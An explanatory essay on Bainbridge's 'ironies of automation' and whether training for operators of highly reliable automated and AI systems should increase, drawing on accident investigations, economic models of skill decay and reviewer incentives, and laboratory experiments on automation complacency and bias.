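# Should Training for Human Operators Increase as Automated Systems Become More Reliable?

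## Bainbridge's claim and what it asks for

Operator training prepares people who supervise automated systems, such as airline pilots using autopilot or technicians in a refinery control room, to step in when those systems fail. Stepping in is called a takeover, as when a ship's officer switches off the automatic steering and takes the helm. Automation in many such settings fails less often than it did a few decades ago. This is a reason to reduce training, because operators who seldom take over make little use of it, but also a reason to increase it, because they get little practice.

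The argument for more training goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper by a psychologist at University College London. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge defined an irony as a set of circumstances whose outcome is the opposite of what one would expect. She described many ironies and covered the one about training in a single sentence.

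The systems she had in mind there are reliable, meaning they nearly always work as intended. Reliability differs from capability, which is how good the output is while the automation is working. A car navigation unit that never crashes is reliable, and it becomes more capable if it finds quicker routes. Greater reliability gives the operator less practice, whereas greater capability mostly makes the automation harder to check.

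### The argument step by step

Designers who think of the operator as slow and error-prone try to remove the operator from the system. But they can only automate what they know how to automate, so the operator keeps the remaining tasks, often with little support. Bainbridge divided these tasks into two kinds: operators must monitor the automation, and when it goes wrong they must take over or call someone more experienced.

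Taking over from automation requires fallback skill, the ability to do the task unaided when the automation is unavailable or wrong, such as landing an aircraft by hand. Bainbridge cited studies of process operators moving a plant from one output level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to the new level, while under inexperienced ones it swung back and forth around the target. The difference lies largely in knowing how far to move a control and when, and these refinements suffer most from disuse. Psychologists call this loss skill decay. It happens, for example, to a driver who learned on a manual gearbox and stalls the car after ten years of driving automatics. An operator who has monitored for years may have become a novice again, and can set the process swinging and then be unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their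 own corrections.

Diagnostic skill fades similarly. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and they acquire a working knowledge of a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens. They do not retain classroom theory without practical exercises. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. If the worry was justified, an automated plant's early record makes it look better than it is, because its first operators had already practised manual control.

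Even operators with intact skills lack a feel for what the process is doing when they have to take over suddenly. Operators of manual plants would arrive in the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that feel, but there is no time for this when automation fails without warning. Later researchers named the result the out-of-the-loop problem, meaning slow or poor takeover by someone who has been watching a process rather than controlling it. For example, a driver who looks up from a phone when the car hands back the steering may brake late. In the 2017 review *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch, a former accident investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites a driving-simulator study in which people in highly automated cars took considerably longer to brake for a vehicle cutting in than people driving manually.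 Drivers who already knew the technology were slower too. Practice can restore a faded skill, but the operator still won't know what the plant was doing just before the takeover.

Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge relied on wartime and post-war vigilance research, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Plants therefore need alarms to detect problems, and someone then has to notice when an alarm is broken. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can copy down figures without taking them in.

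Researchers have since distinguished two ways in which monitoring goes wrong. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, as when a pilot busy on the radio stops glancing at the airspeed. Monitoring can therefore fail when operators are busy as well as during the long, quiet watch that Bainbridge described.

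Automation bias covers errors that people make by relying on an automated aid. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that detection software left unmarked. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice. Robert Charette, in a 2009 IEEE Spectrum article, recalled a German motorist who drove past a stop sign, down a ferry ramp and into the River Havel because his navigation system showed a way across. Usage varies somewhat. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues connect automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice, so an omission error would count as complacency.

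Finally, operators take over when something is already wrong with the process, and controlling it will probably require unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that the operator should then have more skill and a lighter workload than average, whereas automation tends to leave operators less skilled, so they have to work harder to compensate.

This led Bainbridge to the sentence that people in the training debate remember her for. "Perhaps the final irony", she wrote, is that the most successful automated systems, the ones that rarely require manual intervention, "may need the greatest investment in human operator training". Later writers tend to drop the "perhaps" and the "may". In the sentence just before, she observed that where alarms go off throughout the day, operators get plenty of experience of controlling the process and thinking about it as part of their normal work. When a plant becomes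 reliable, its operators lose that practice, and somebody has to pay to replace it.

### What training consists of and where it stops helping

Initial training brings a newcomer up to the standard for qualification. Recurrent training repeats some of it at intervals, often in a simulator. An airline pilot, for example, returns to rehearse an engine failure and, as Strauch notes, must pass a flight examination at least once a year. The third method is manual practice during normal work, with the automation switched off for a while. Bainbridge preferred this where the plant allows it and suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. She added that managers who found the idea laughable would have to provide simulator practice instead. Besides preserving skill, handing control back to the operator from time to time may prevent the decline in monitoring, according to *A connectionist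 model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which presents a computational model of the effect.

Bainbridge did not assume that operators always need an expensive simulator. A very primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process. Simple pictures of a control panel are enough to teach some fault-finding, provided that the fault shows up in the steady readings and the operator has time to wait for them to settle. Faults that appear only as changes over time require a dynamic simulator. Fast, accurate reactions require a high-fidelity one, and Bainbridge considered that expense necessary.

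She also specified where training is the wrong remedy. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If a failure can develop within seconds, as in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, no human can respond in time, and the designers must provide a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If they cannot, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Training is useful for slower failures in systems that cannot simply stop and that someone must stabilise, such as an aircraft in flight. Operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic, but only if the trainers understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category.

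No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, and engineers may not know how a plant will behave in a fault they can predict but have never seen. Bainbridge inferred that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. A trainer can present rare events that trainees have not met and have them practise solving problems with the information at hand. She saw little sense in drilling people to follow written procedures and then relying on their intelligence when the procedures don't cover a situation.

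Her point depends on transfer of training, the extent to which practice in one setting improves performance in a different, real one. Transfer occurs when rehearsing a blocked airspeed sensor in the simulator helps a pilot cope with a faulty altimeter in the air. Strauch gives an example of transfer failing. In 2010 a pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and controllers in Edmonton misread the alarms for more than 17 hours. They took the rupture for a harmless break in the flow of oil and twice restarted the pumps. Their simulator sessions had become routine over the years and did not prepare them to recognise the rupture, so more sessions of the same kind would hardly have helped.

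### What "greatest investment" could mean

Bainbridge did not say how to measure investment, and her sentence could mean at least three things: more hours of training for each operator, more total spending on training, or a larger share of the safety budget. One of these can rise while another falls, because automation usually reduces the number of operators.

Suppose a plant employs 20 operators and gives each of them 40 hours of training a year. At $100 an hour, those 800 hours cost $80,000, or a fifth of a $400,000 safety budget. The plant then automates, keeps five operators and doubles their training to 80 hours each. Total training falls to 400 hours and $40,000. If the safety budget stays the same, training's share of it drops to a tenth. If the budget shrinks to $160,000, the share rises to a quarter. A manager could claim to have followed Bainbridge or to have ignored her, depending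 on whether training is measured per operator, in total or as a share of the safety budget.

Bainbridge's reasoning best supports reading her claim as one about training hours per operator, because individual operators lose skill when failures become too rare to give them practice. Total spending depends on how many operators remain, which she did not discuss. Training's share of the budget depends on what else the money could buy, and she compared training with other uses of the money only in her remarks on fast failures and cheap shut-downs.

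Saying that operators "need" more training also assumes a standard they must reach. One such standard is a performance floor, which requires operators to reach a stated level whenever the automation fails, however rarely that happens. For example, a regulator might insist that every pilot be able to land by hand if the autopilot fails, even if that happens only once in a career. Under a floor, the rarity of failure does not lower the required level, so operators who get less practice at work must get more elsewhere. Without a floor, an employer would weigh the cost of training against the losses it prevents, and each hour of training prevents less loss as failures become rarer. Formal models describe this trade-off in detail. Much of the disagreement over Bainbridge's claim is about whether a floor is justified, and in which industries.

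### How the claim has fared

Strauch counted about 1,800 scholarly works citing Bainbridge's paper by November 2016, compared with 564 for an influential paper on flight-deck automation that Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry had published three years before Bainbridge's. These counts show that the paper has been influential, but its conjecture could still be wrong.

Strauch's better evidence comes from accidents, several of which he helped to investigate. The cruise ship *Crown Princess* fits Bainbridge's 1983 account closely. Her captain and his deputy, the staff captain, entered the wrong sea state into the automated navigation system, and when the ship began to wander they raised the steering limit to silence the alarms. They then handed the watch to the second mate, who knew nothing of the settings, and left the bridge. As the turns grew, the second mate took manual control, as operators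 learn to do, but his corrections caused wider and wider swings until the ship heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. Like the novice in Bainbridge's argument, he made the system oscillate and could not tell the fault from his own inputs. The investigators named inadequate training as a contributing cause, but they meant training in the use of the navigation system, not practice at steering by hand.

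Other cases in the review support more training less clearly. Airliners had accidents in New York in 1984, Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013 after pilots left the automatic throttle to control airspeed and stopped monitoring the speed themselves. Airlines and regulators normally respond to such an error by changing training, procedures or oversight, and they had nearly thirty years to do so between the first accident and the last. In San Francisco, the throttle had stopped controlling speed after a routine pilot action. Boeing had not told its customers that this could happen, and the only cue was a small change on a display. The airline had also discouraged its pilots from flying by hand, even occasionally. Better training or a more noticeable warning might have helped.

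Accidents are a biased sample because they include only the takeovers that failed, so they cannot show how often operators cope or how much training contributes when they do. Strauch reports that accidents in aviation, chemical refining and nuclear power have become less frequent. Around 1983, the United States commonly had two or three major air transport accidents a year. When he wrote in 2017, its most recent fatal commercial jet accident had been in San Francisco four years earlier. He attributes the improvement to a combination of more reliable equipment, better procedures, closer oversight and improved training. The review does not separate their contributions, so both sides of the argument over training can cite the trend.

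### The positions in dispute

Some writers largely accept the claim and would spend more on training. *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) reviewed case studies from three fields and argued that growing dependence on technology calls for more highly skilled and better-practised people. Strauch adds that companies left to themselves are likely to train too little. Training costs money and brings in no revenue, so they have little incentive to go beyond what regulators require. He cites a 2013 finding by the US Federal Aviation Administration that pilots in many cases teach themselves the automation on ordinary flights. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a grim example of economising on training. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) recounts that Boeing insisted pilots moving from earlier 737s should need no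 extra training, and that the pilots did not know about the software that pushed the nose down. An engineer could fairly reply that the remedy was to fix the software rather than add training.

That reply belongs to the opposing position, which is to spend less on training and design the human out of the system. *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), an article on the practitioner's website Human Factors 101, states the principle that designers often achieve more by removing opportunities for human error at the outset than by relying on people's competence or written procedures. Bainbridge agreed in the case of fast failures and cheap shut-downs. She objected to going further because designers make errors too, and whatever they cannot automate falls to the operator. Peter Neumann, a specialist in technology risk whom Charette interviewed for IEEE Spectrum, made the related point that efforts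 to make computer systems more reliable also tend to make them more complex, and so harder to understand and potentially more prone to error. Neither objection shows that training is the better investment, which depends on what each remedy costs and prevents in a particular system.

A third group would leave the budget roughly where it is and change what it pays for. Bainbridge's preference for general strategies supports this approach, as does the stale simulator training of the pipeline controllers. Hollnagel and Dekker supply some of the theory, borrowing a distinction from 1959 between training that makes people "shorter", by confining them to the performance the system requires, and training that makes them "longer", by extending what they can do. They distrust the first kind because working systems depend on people adapting to conditions the designers did not foresee. Martyn Thomas,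 a fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering, made a blunter suggestion to Charette: turn the automation off routinely and see what happens. Strauch would also have designers show that each additional function improves the operator's performance before they install it, since operators have to learn every function that is added.

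## What formal models say about rarer failures

When failures are rarer, training is useful less often, but untrained operators are also more likely to handle each failure badly. Formal models calculate which effect is larger under stated assumptions. They cannot settle the question alone, because their numbers are mostly chosen for illustration rather than measured in a workplace.

### A break-even example

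Imagine a company that runs an automated operation 1 million times a year. (All the figures here are invented.) The automation fails once in 100,000 operations, so operators take over ten times a year. A failed takeover costs $50 million. Operators without recurrent training recover in 80% of takeovers and trained operators in 90%. The yearly benefit of training is

operations × failure rate × loss per failed takeover × gain in recovery probability

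which comes to 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × $50 million × 0.1, or $50 million. The company should buy the training if it costs less than that.

Engineers then make failures ten times rarer. Operators now take over once a year, and the untrained ones lose so much skill that they recover from only 40% of failures, while trained operators still recover from 90%. Training raises the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points instead of 10, but there are a tenth as many takeovers, so the benefit halves to $25 million. If the better automation also lets the company run five times as many operations, there are five takeovers a year and the benefit rises to $125 million.

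More generally, suppose failures become k times rarer, the number of operations is multiplied by n, and the gain from training is multiplied by m. If the loss per failed takeover stays the same, the total benefit is multiplied by nm/k, so it rises only if nm is greater than k. In the example, k is 10 and m is 5, so the benefit rises only if the number of operations more than doubles.

If operations do not grow, the benefit of training rises only if the gain from training grows faster than failures decline. This can happen for a while. If failures had become only twice as rare while untrained recovery fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the gain would have tripled and the benefit would have risen to $75 million. But the gain cannot exceed the trained operators' recovery rate of 0.9, which is nine times the initial gain. Once failures are ten times rarer, the benefit would be at most $45 million, even if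 untrained operators never recovered. At a constant volume of work, sufficiently reliable automation therefore always reduces the expected losses that training prevents.

Growth in operations supports Bainbridge's claim only in some cases, because she was reasoning about each operator's training. If the company hires operators in proportion to its fivefold growth, the total benefit rises to two and a half times its original level, but the benefit per operator halves. If the same operators supervise all the extra work, the benefit per operator also rises to two and a half times its original level.

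The calculation also simplifies training. It compares a whole programme with none, whereas a manager usually has to decide on a few hours more or less. It also assumes that the same spending keeps trained operators at 90%, even though the programme must supply practice that real failures no longer provide.

### Practice at work and the skill a firm will pay for

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models skill loss as a result of how a firm organises work. In the model, a firm uses an AI system that does a task better than the operator but sometimes fails. The firm decides what share of the work to route through the operator, either as hands-on work or as close review. A larger share lowers output today but preserves the operator's skill for when the AI fails. This hands-on share is more like the short spell of manual control that Bainbridge wanted in every shift than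 a simulator course.

Operators in the model lose skill when they leave the task to a working AI and gain it when they stay involved. Write h for the hands-on share, π for the probability that the AI fails, γ for the rate of erosion and φ for the rate of learning. In each period the operator loses γ(1−h)(1−π) and gains φhπ(1−π), both multiplied by the gap between the AI's capability and the operator's skill. The term π(1−π) reflects an assumption that people learn most from a system that mostly works but occasionally leaves them to do the job alone. Setting the loss equal to the gain, and cancelling what appears on both sides, gives the hands-on share that holds skill constant:

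h = γ/(φπ + γ)

The required hands-on share rises as failures become rarer. With γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, values from one of the paper's illustrations, an operator needs a hands-on share of 57% when the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% when it fails 10% of the time, and 98% when it fails 1% of the time. At 98%, the AI does almost nothing on its own. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) applies the same formula to particular occupations and gets 92% for radiology, assuming a 10% failure rate, and 75% for software development, assuming 30%. These estimates are calibrated from published evidence, and nobody has checked them by observing radiologists at different hands-on shares.

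The formula supports Bainbridge's argument that a reliable system deprives people of practice, but the result depends heavily on how operators learn. Singh and colleagues also consider other patterns of learning. If operators learn only from working alongside a functioning AI, and nothing from its failures, the required share does not change with reliability. With the same γ and φ, it stays at 37.5%. A simulator also weakens the link between reliability and lost practice, because an instructor can stage a failure in every session, however rarely failures happen at work. The near-impossible 98% therefore supports simulator practice at least as much as it supports more manual work.

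The model also covers how much skill the firm wants. For a single firm, whose operators have no rival employer to move to, the target skill s* satisfies

W′(s*) = λR[π₂ − δ/(β(φπ₁ + γ))]

The left side is the extra wage the firm pays for slightly more skill. The right side is the extra revenue from that skill when the AI fails in the next period, minus the output the firm gives up now to build it. The AI fails with probability π₁ now and π₂ in the next period, λR is the revenue from a full load of correct work, δ is how much the operator's involvement reduces output, and β discounts the future.

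When the firm expects fewer failures, π₂ falls, and so does the target. In the same illustration, lowering π₂ from 0.35 to 0.30 cuts the target from about 0.25 to about 0.08, on a scale where the AI's capability is between 0.5 and 0.6. The drop is steep partly because wages in the illustration rise almost in proportion to skill. Once the expected failure rate falls to 10%, the firm pays for no hands-on work.

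As failures become rarer, an operator needs a larger share of hands-on work to stay equally skilled, while the firm has less reason to maintain that skill. Bainbridge described what operators need, but a manager who cuts training may be responding correctly to the firm's smaller gain from skilled operators. Still, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) find in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* that when skill depends on how people work, more AI assistance can lower their productivity through skill loss.

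Singh and colleagues then let operators change jobs. Two identical firms pay the same market wage for a given level of skill, so they compete on how much skill their jobs build. A firm may therefore offer hands-on work to attract operators even if it expects little benefit from their fallback skill. A single firm concentrates this work on its least skilled operators, who have the most to learn and are cheapest to bring up to a useful level, whereas competing firms favour operators who are nearly as good as the AI. These operators lose less output by practising and gain more in later wages.

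Job mobility can increase hands-on work, but it does not clearly justify training on very reliable systems. In the paper's example, hands-on work peaks when the AI fails about half the time. Below that rate, fewer failures reduce hands-on work, as they do for a single firm. Trained people can also leave. When operators respond weakly to differences between jobs, each firm provides no more hands-on work than a single firm would, and usually less. In another example, one firm develops its operators fully, while its rival develops none and draws on the same pool of skilled people. The rival earns more per operator, 7.73 against 7.47. Requiring every employer to train would remove that advantage.

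### Better checkers and weaker reserves

Many operators check work that automation has already checked, and their skill is useful in this role even when nothing has broken down. Gan and Gan (2026) study this case in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, using the example of an organisation whose staff review software changes with the help of an automated analysis service that is sometimes unavailable.

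The model borrows from signal detection theory, the standard statistical account of how people tell a signal from noise. A change either contains a particular error or does not. Reviewers see imperfect evidence and flag the change when the evidence passes a threshold, which the organisation sets so that they wrongly flag 5% of clean changes. A quantity called d′ measures how clearly errors stand out from clean work. Its square is a simple sum:

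d′² = 0.25 + K + G

The 0.25 stands for evidence that people without special training can use, K for the reviewers' expertise and G for what the automated checker adds. The share of errors that reviewers detect is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.645 is the threshold that gives a 5% false-alarm rate. G is 16 for a strong checker and zero when the checker is down.

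Because detection cannot exceed 100%, extra evidence adds little when detection is already high. A strong checker and reviewers with an expertise (K) of 0.48 together detect 99.3% of errors. Raising K more than tenfold, to 5.12, would increase that only to 99.9%. When the checker is down, the same increase in K would raise detection from 21.5% to 75.0%. An organisation whose checker usually works mostly sees the smaller improvement.

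Gan and Gan then let the organisation choose how much expertise to maintain. It loses 15% of its expertise each period and can replace the loss by keeping some routine work for practice or by paying for training. It bears all the harm from undetected errors and minimises the combined cost of those errors and this upkeep. The checker is down a fifth of the time, usually in long spells. The table gives results for three checkers after a long period without an interruption.

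| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation keeps no routine practice and only a little training. When the checker fails, its reviewers are not much better at detecting errors than people with no special training, who would detect about 13%. They are weak mainly at the start, because the organisation begins rebuilding at once and has nearly caught up after ten periods.

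All three checkers in the table are down equally often but differ in how much they reveal while working, so comparing them shows the effect of capability and does not directly show the effect of rarer failures. In the single-firm model of Singh and colleagues, greater capability does not change how much practice the firm provides, because operators matter there only when the AI fails. In Gan and Gan's model, reviewers also contribute while the checker works, and a better checker replaces part of that contribution.

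The organisation is not making a mistake by its own standard. Over a long run of working and interrupted periods, it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the worst. During interruptions alone, it misses 41.3% with the best checker and 23.0% with the worst. The result does not always hold, because a better checker can make expertise more valuable if the organisation tolerates very few false alarms and its checker is weak. The simple sum also leaves out tools whose output only an expert can interpret.

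The length of interruptions, as well as their frequency, affects when expertise is worth having. If the checker is down 20% of the time and fails in long spells, a first unit of expertise in the intermediate case is worth 4.38 during an interruption and 1.98 while the checker works. If it is down just as often but each period's state is independent of the last, that unit is worth 2.46 whether or not the checker is working. A training manager therefore needs to know how long interruptions last as well as the supplier's figure for average uptime.

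An organisation that plans to skip routine practice and retrain people once a failure occurs needs a reserve of expertise, because training takes time. Suppose reviewers need an expertise of 1 to do the job acceptably, they lose 10% of their expertise each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure begins. If they start at 1, they fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 before help arrives. To remain at 1 or above, they must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. In general, the required starting expertise is the minimum divided by q^(L−1), where q is the share of expertise that survives each period and L is the delay in periods.

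A delay of twelve periods at the same rate of loss would require more than three times the minimum. These rates of loss are hypothetical, and measured rates vary by skill. The organisation needs less if trainees are already due to finish, if the interruption is short, or if doing the work by hand during the interruption restores skill. The formula does not include how often interruptions occur.

### Minimising expected loss or meeting a floor

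An organisation that minimises expected loss multiplies the harm from each failed takeover by the chance that it happens. A performance floor applies however rarely takeovers are needed. In the break-even example, a floor might require operators to recover in 90% of takeovers. The company would then look for the cheapest way to reach 90%, and it could not accept a lower rate even though the automation had become ten times more reliable.

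Gan and Gan's illustration estimates the added cost of a floor that requires reviewers to detect at least half of all errors during any interruption. With the two weaker checkers, the floor adds no cost because the organisation already keeps that much expertise. With the best checker, it adds 0.106 per period to a cost of 0.701, or about 15%. The total of 0.807 is still well below the 1.203 per period for the intermediate checker, so refusing the best checker to protect skills would raise costs.

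Training is only one way to reach a floor. If reviewers accept false alarms on 20% of clean changes instead of 5%, the organisation with the best checker detects 50.6% of errors at the start of an interruption with no additional expertise, but somebody has to deal with the extra false alarms. An independent second checker might also reach the floor, or the organisation might suspend the work until the first checker is back.

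The main argument against a floor is that its cost per accident prevented rises without limit as failures become rarer. If the company in the break-even example improved its automation to one failure in 100 million operations, it would expect one takeover a century at 1 million operations a year. Even if training raised the recovery rate from zero to 90%, the benefit would average $450,000 a year. A programme costing $10 million a year would be worth buying only if a failed takeover cost more than $1.1 billion, but a floor would require it regardless.

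Supporters of a floor can reply that a company can seldom tell from its own records how likely or how long rare interruptions are, and that a floor doesn't need those estimates. If errors are more common during interruptions, perhaps because the same software update disables the checker and introduces the errors, a policy that assumes errors are equally common at all times keeps too little expertise. A floor still specifies the share of errors that reviewers must catch. These replies are strongest when a failure could cause very large losses and the records are thin, and weaker when the company has reliable data and its worst failure would be expensive but tolerable.

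### Paying people to stay alert

An operator may have the skill to catch an error and still not look for it. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises a 2025 working paper by Wharton's Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the cost of motivating people to check AI output. When AI rarely errs, people who check its output almost always find it correct, and the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply. Even where a human and an AI together would give the best results, a firm may sensibly rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or limit its use of AI. It may even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a 2020 model by Athey and colleagues in which an organisation may hold back investment in AI reliability so that its workers keep gathering information.

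Suppose that a firm pays a reviewer an amount R for each correct result, that the AI makes an error with probability p, and that the reviewer's chance of catching an error equals their effort, on a scale from 0 to 1. Effort changes the result only when the AI has made an error, so each unit of effort adds R × p to the reviewer's expected pay. If effort costs the reviewer the equivalent of half its square in pay, the reviewer chooses an effort of R × p. To obtain an effort of 0.8, the firm must pay 8 per correct result when the AI makes an error once in ten times and 800 when it makes one once in a thousand, although the effort costs the reviewer only 0.32 in both cases.

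Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and reviewers are indifferent to risk, the payment needed to sustain a given effort must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Other schemes that depend only on accuracy may need less, but the payment must still grow at least with the logarithm of 1/p, so it has no upper limit. Random spot checks do not avoid the problem, because nearly all the results a firm checks will be correct whether or not the reviewer looked at them.

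Their remedy is to plant errors. The firm corrupts a small share of the AI's output, or inserts past cases that the AI got wrong, and pays the reviewer a bonus for each planted error caught. The reviewer's effort then depends on how often the firm plants errors rather than how often the AI makes them. In the same simple case, planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying a bonus of 16 for each one caught produces an effort of 0.8. The bonuses average 0.64 per task however reliable the AI becomes, but the firm must also pay to prepare the planted cases.

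So vigilance becomes more expensive because the firm pays for accuracy, and the firm can avoid this by paying for something else. Planted errors could also provide some of the practice that reviewers lose when failures become rare. However, the proof assumes that all reviewers are alike and that the firm knows how effort translates into accuracy. Reviewers must also be unable to recognise a planted error without doing the check. The method suits people who check documents or images better than it suits flight crews, since an airline cannot safely plant an engine failure on a passenger flight.

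These models also leave out motives other than pay. The Wharton article describes professional norms as too weak to sustain attention by themselves, but a pilot who neglects the instruments also risks their own life. The incentive problem is probably more serious for someone who reviews hundreds of insurance claims a day than for a pilot.

### Where the assumptions matter

Singh and colleagues assume that everyone knows how reliable the AI is and how its reliability will change. Yin and colleagues assume that reviewers know the AI's exact error rate when they choose how much effort to make. Real operators have to guess both the error rate and how it will change. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge what an AI system can do. It finds that their misjudgement affects how much effort they make, and therefore whether a better AI improves the joint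 result.

Managers also have to guess the failure rate. If the company in the break-even example saw no failures in a million operations, its record would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as three per million. With a gain in recovery of 0.5, training could be worth anywhere from almost nothing to $75 million a year. This uncertainty makes a precise calculation of expected loss less convincing, but it does not automatically favour either more training or less.

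All the fallback calculations so far also assume that somebody notices the failure. In Gan and Gan's model, the organisation knows when its checker is down and starts rebuilding at once. In Singh and colleagues' model, the operator works at full skill as soon as the AI fails, with no delay from having been out of the loop. Neither assumption holds when a failure is silent. Reviewers keep relying on evidence that the checker no longer provides, and the wait for new training begins only when someone discovers the fault.

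Gan and Gan suggest testing the checker regularly on fresh cases from current work, to catch any decline in its performance before anyone declares an outage. Such tests could be a better use of money than more practice. If operators in the break-even example failed to notice half the failures, training in recovery alone would lose half its value. Training in monitoring might then be worth more, if it changes what operators notice.

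The remaining assumption is that the firm bears all the harm. Gan and Gan relax it for the intermediate checker. An organisation that bears only 30% of the damage maintains expertise of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and it detects 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first fails. In the break-even example, the same share would reduce the company's benefit from $25 million to $7.5 million. The company would then refuse a $10 million programme even though the total benefit exceeds the price. In the model of Singh and colleagues, the firm loses only revenue when a task goes wrong, so it too would undervalue skill wherever mistakes harm outsiders.

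The mismatch can also exist within an organisation. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who weigh the burden on themselves when deciding how carefully to check, while their institution judges them by results. Very small differences in workers' ability to verify the AI's output can then lead to sharply different behaviour. Training could therefore have a large effect if it lifts someone past the threshold where behaviour changes, but almost none otherwise.

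Liability is one way to make a firm bear more of the harm. Bauer examines another use for it, in which a firm accepts liability to show clients that its staff have kept their fallback skill. This promise is cheaper for a firm whose staff can rescue a failed job. But contract law limits how large or small the promise may be and affects whether a client can afford to enforce it, so the signal works only in some combinations of country and occupation. A liable firm also still bases its decisions on expected loss. Even if it pays for every error it causes, it may let skills fall below the level a floor would require, as the organisation in Gan and Gan's model does with the best checker.

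## Laboratory experiments on training people to monitor automation

Training people to monitor automation is worthwhile only if it helps them catch more failures of a system that nearly always works. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this in a series of experiments by showing some participants a failure before they had to rely on the automation. Seeing a failure helped participants more than being warned about failures, but mainly in catching failures of the same kind.

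### Meeting failures in training

For the 2008 conference paper *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system keeps oxygen, pressure, temperature and other cabin conditions within set limits until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor. An automated aid then raises an alarm, displays a diagnosis and lists the steps for the operator to take. Operators can check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stays hidden until they click on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the log of clicks showed the researchers what each person had checked. The students also had two side tasks competing for their attention, recording a value every minute and clicking on a symbol whenever it appeared.

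The 24 students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the experimenters warned them all that it might fail and told them to check it. For half of them, the aid then raised no alarm for two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how well they had detected the faults. For the other half, the aid handled all ten correctly. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth and last.

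The table compares the two groups, leaving out one student who had not followed the instructions.

| Measure | Met missed alarms in training | Had only the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was on | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
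| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Students who had experienced missed alarms checked about a third more readings while everything seemed normal than students who had not. At the first fault that triggered no alarm, 2 of these 11 students made an omission error, compared with 8 of the 10 others. The difference is large but comes from very few people.

By the second silent fault, students who had received only the warning did almost as well as those who had been trained. They had apparently learned from one missed alarm during the test what the others had learned in training, so the training mainly protected people against the first miss. That protection is valuable if the first missed alarm could wreck a plant, but much less so if misses do little harm and happen often enough for operators to learn from them at work. Operators of very reliable automation get little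 chance to learn that way.

The wrong diagnosis at the end misled most students in both groups. About three-quarters sent the wrong repair order, a commission error, even though the aid had already failed twice during the test. Students who avoided this error had checked 89% of the relevant readings during the nine faults that the aid handled correctly, compared with 49% for students who made the error. However, practice with missed alarms had not made students check diagnoses more carefully.

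### Why the benefit was specific

The Berlin group's other experiment of 2008, also with 24 participants, used false diagnoses in training instead of missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues report that people who had met false diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but did not look at more readings while the aid was silent. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21% of participants in that experiment followed a false diagnosis.

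The two kinds of failure call for different habits, and someone can acquire either without the other. After a missed alarm, people learn to look at the gauges when nothing seems wrong, whereas a false diagnosis leads them to look again after an alarm sounds, before they act on the advice.

Bahner and colleagues regard this specificity as desirable, because operators should trust each function of an aid as much as it deserves. An operator who distrusted everything after one kind of failure would waste time checking the parts that work. However, an earlier study by Muir and Moray found that distrust spreads from one function of a system to others, so the Berlin pattern may not hold everywhere. In addition, the finding that false diagnoses did not change behaviour in quiet periods came from an exploratory analysis.

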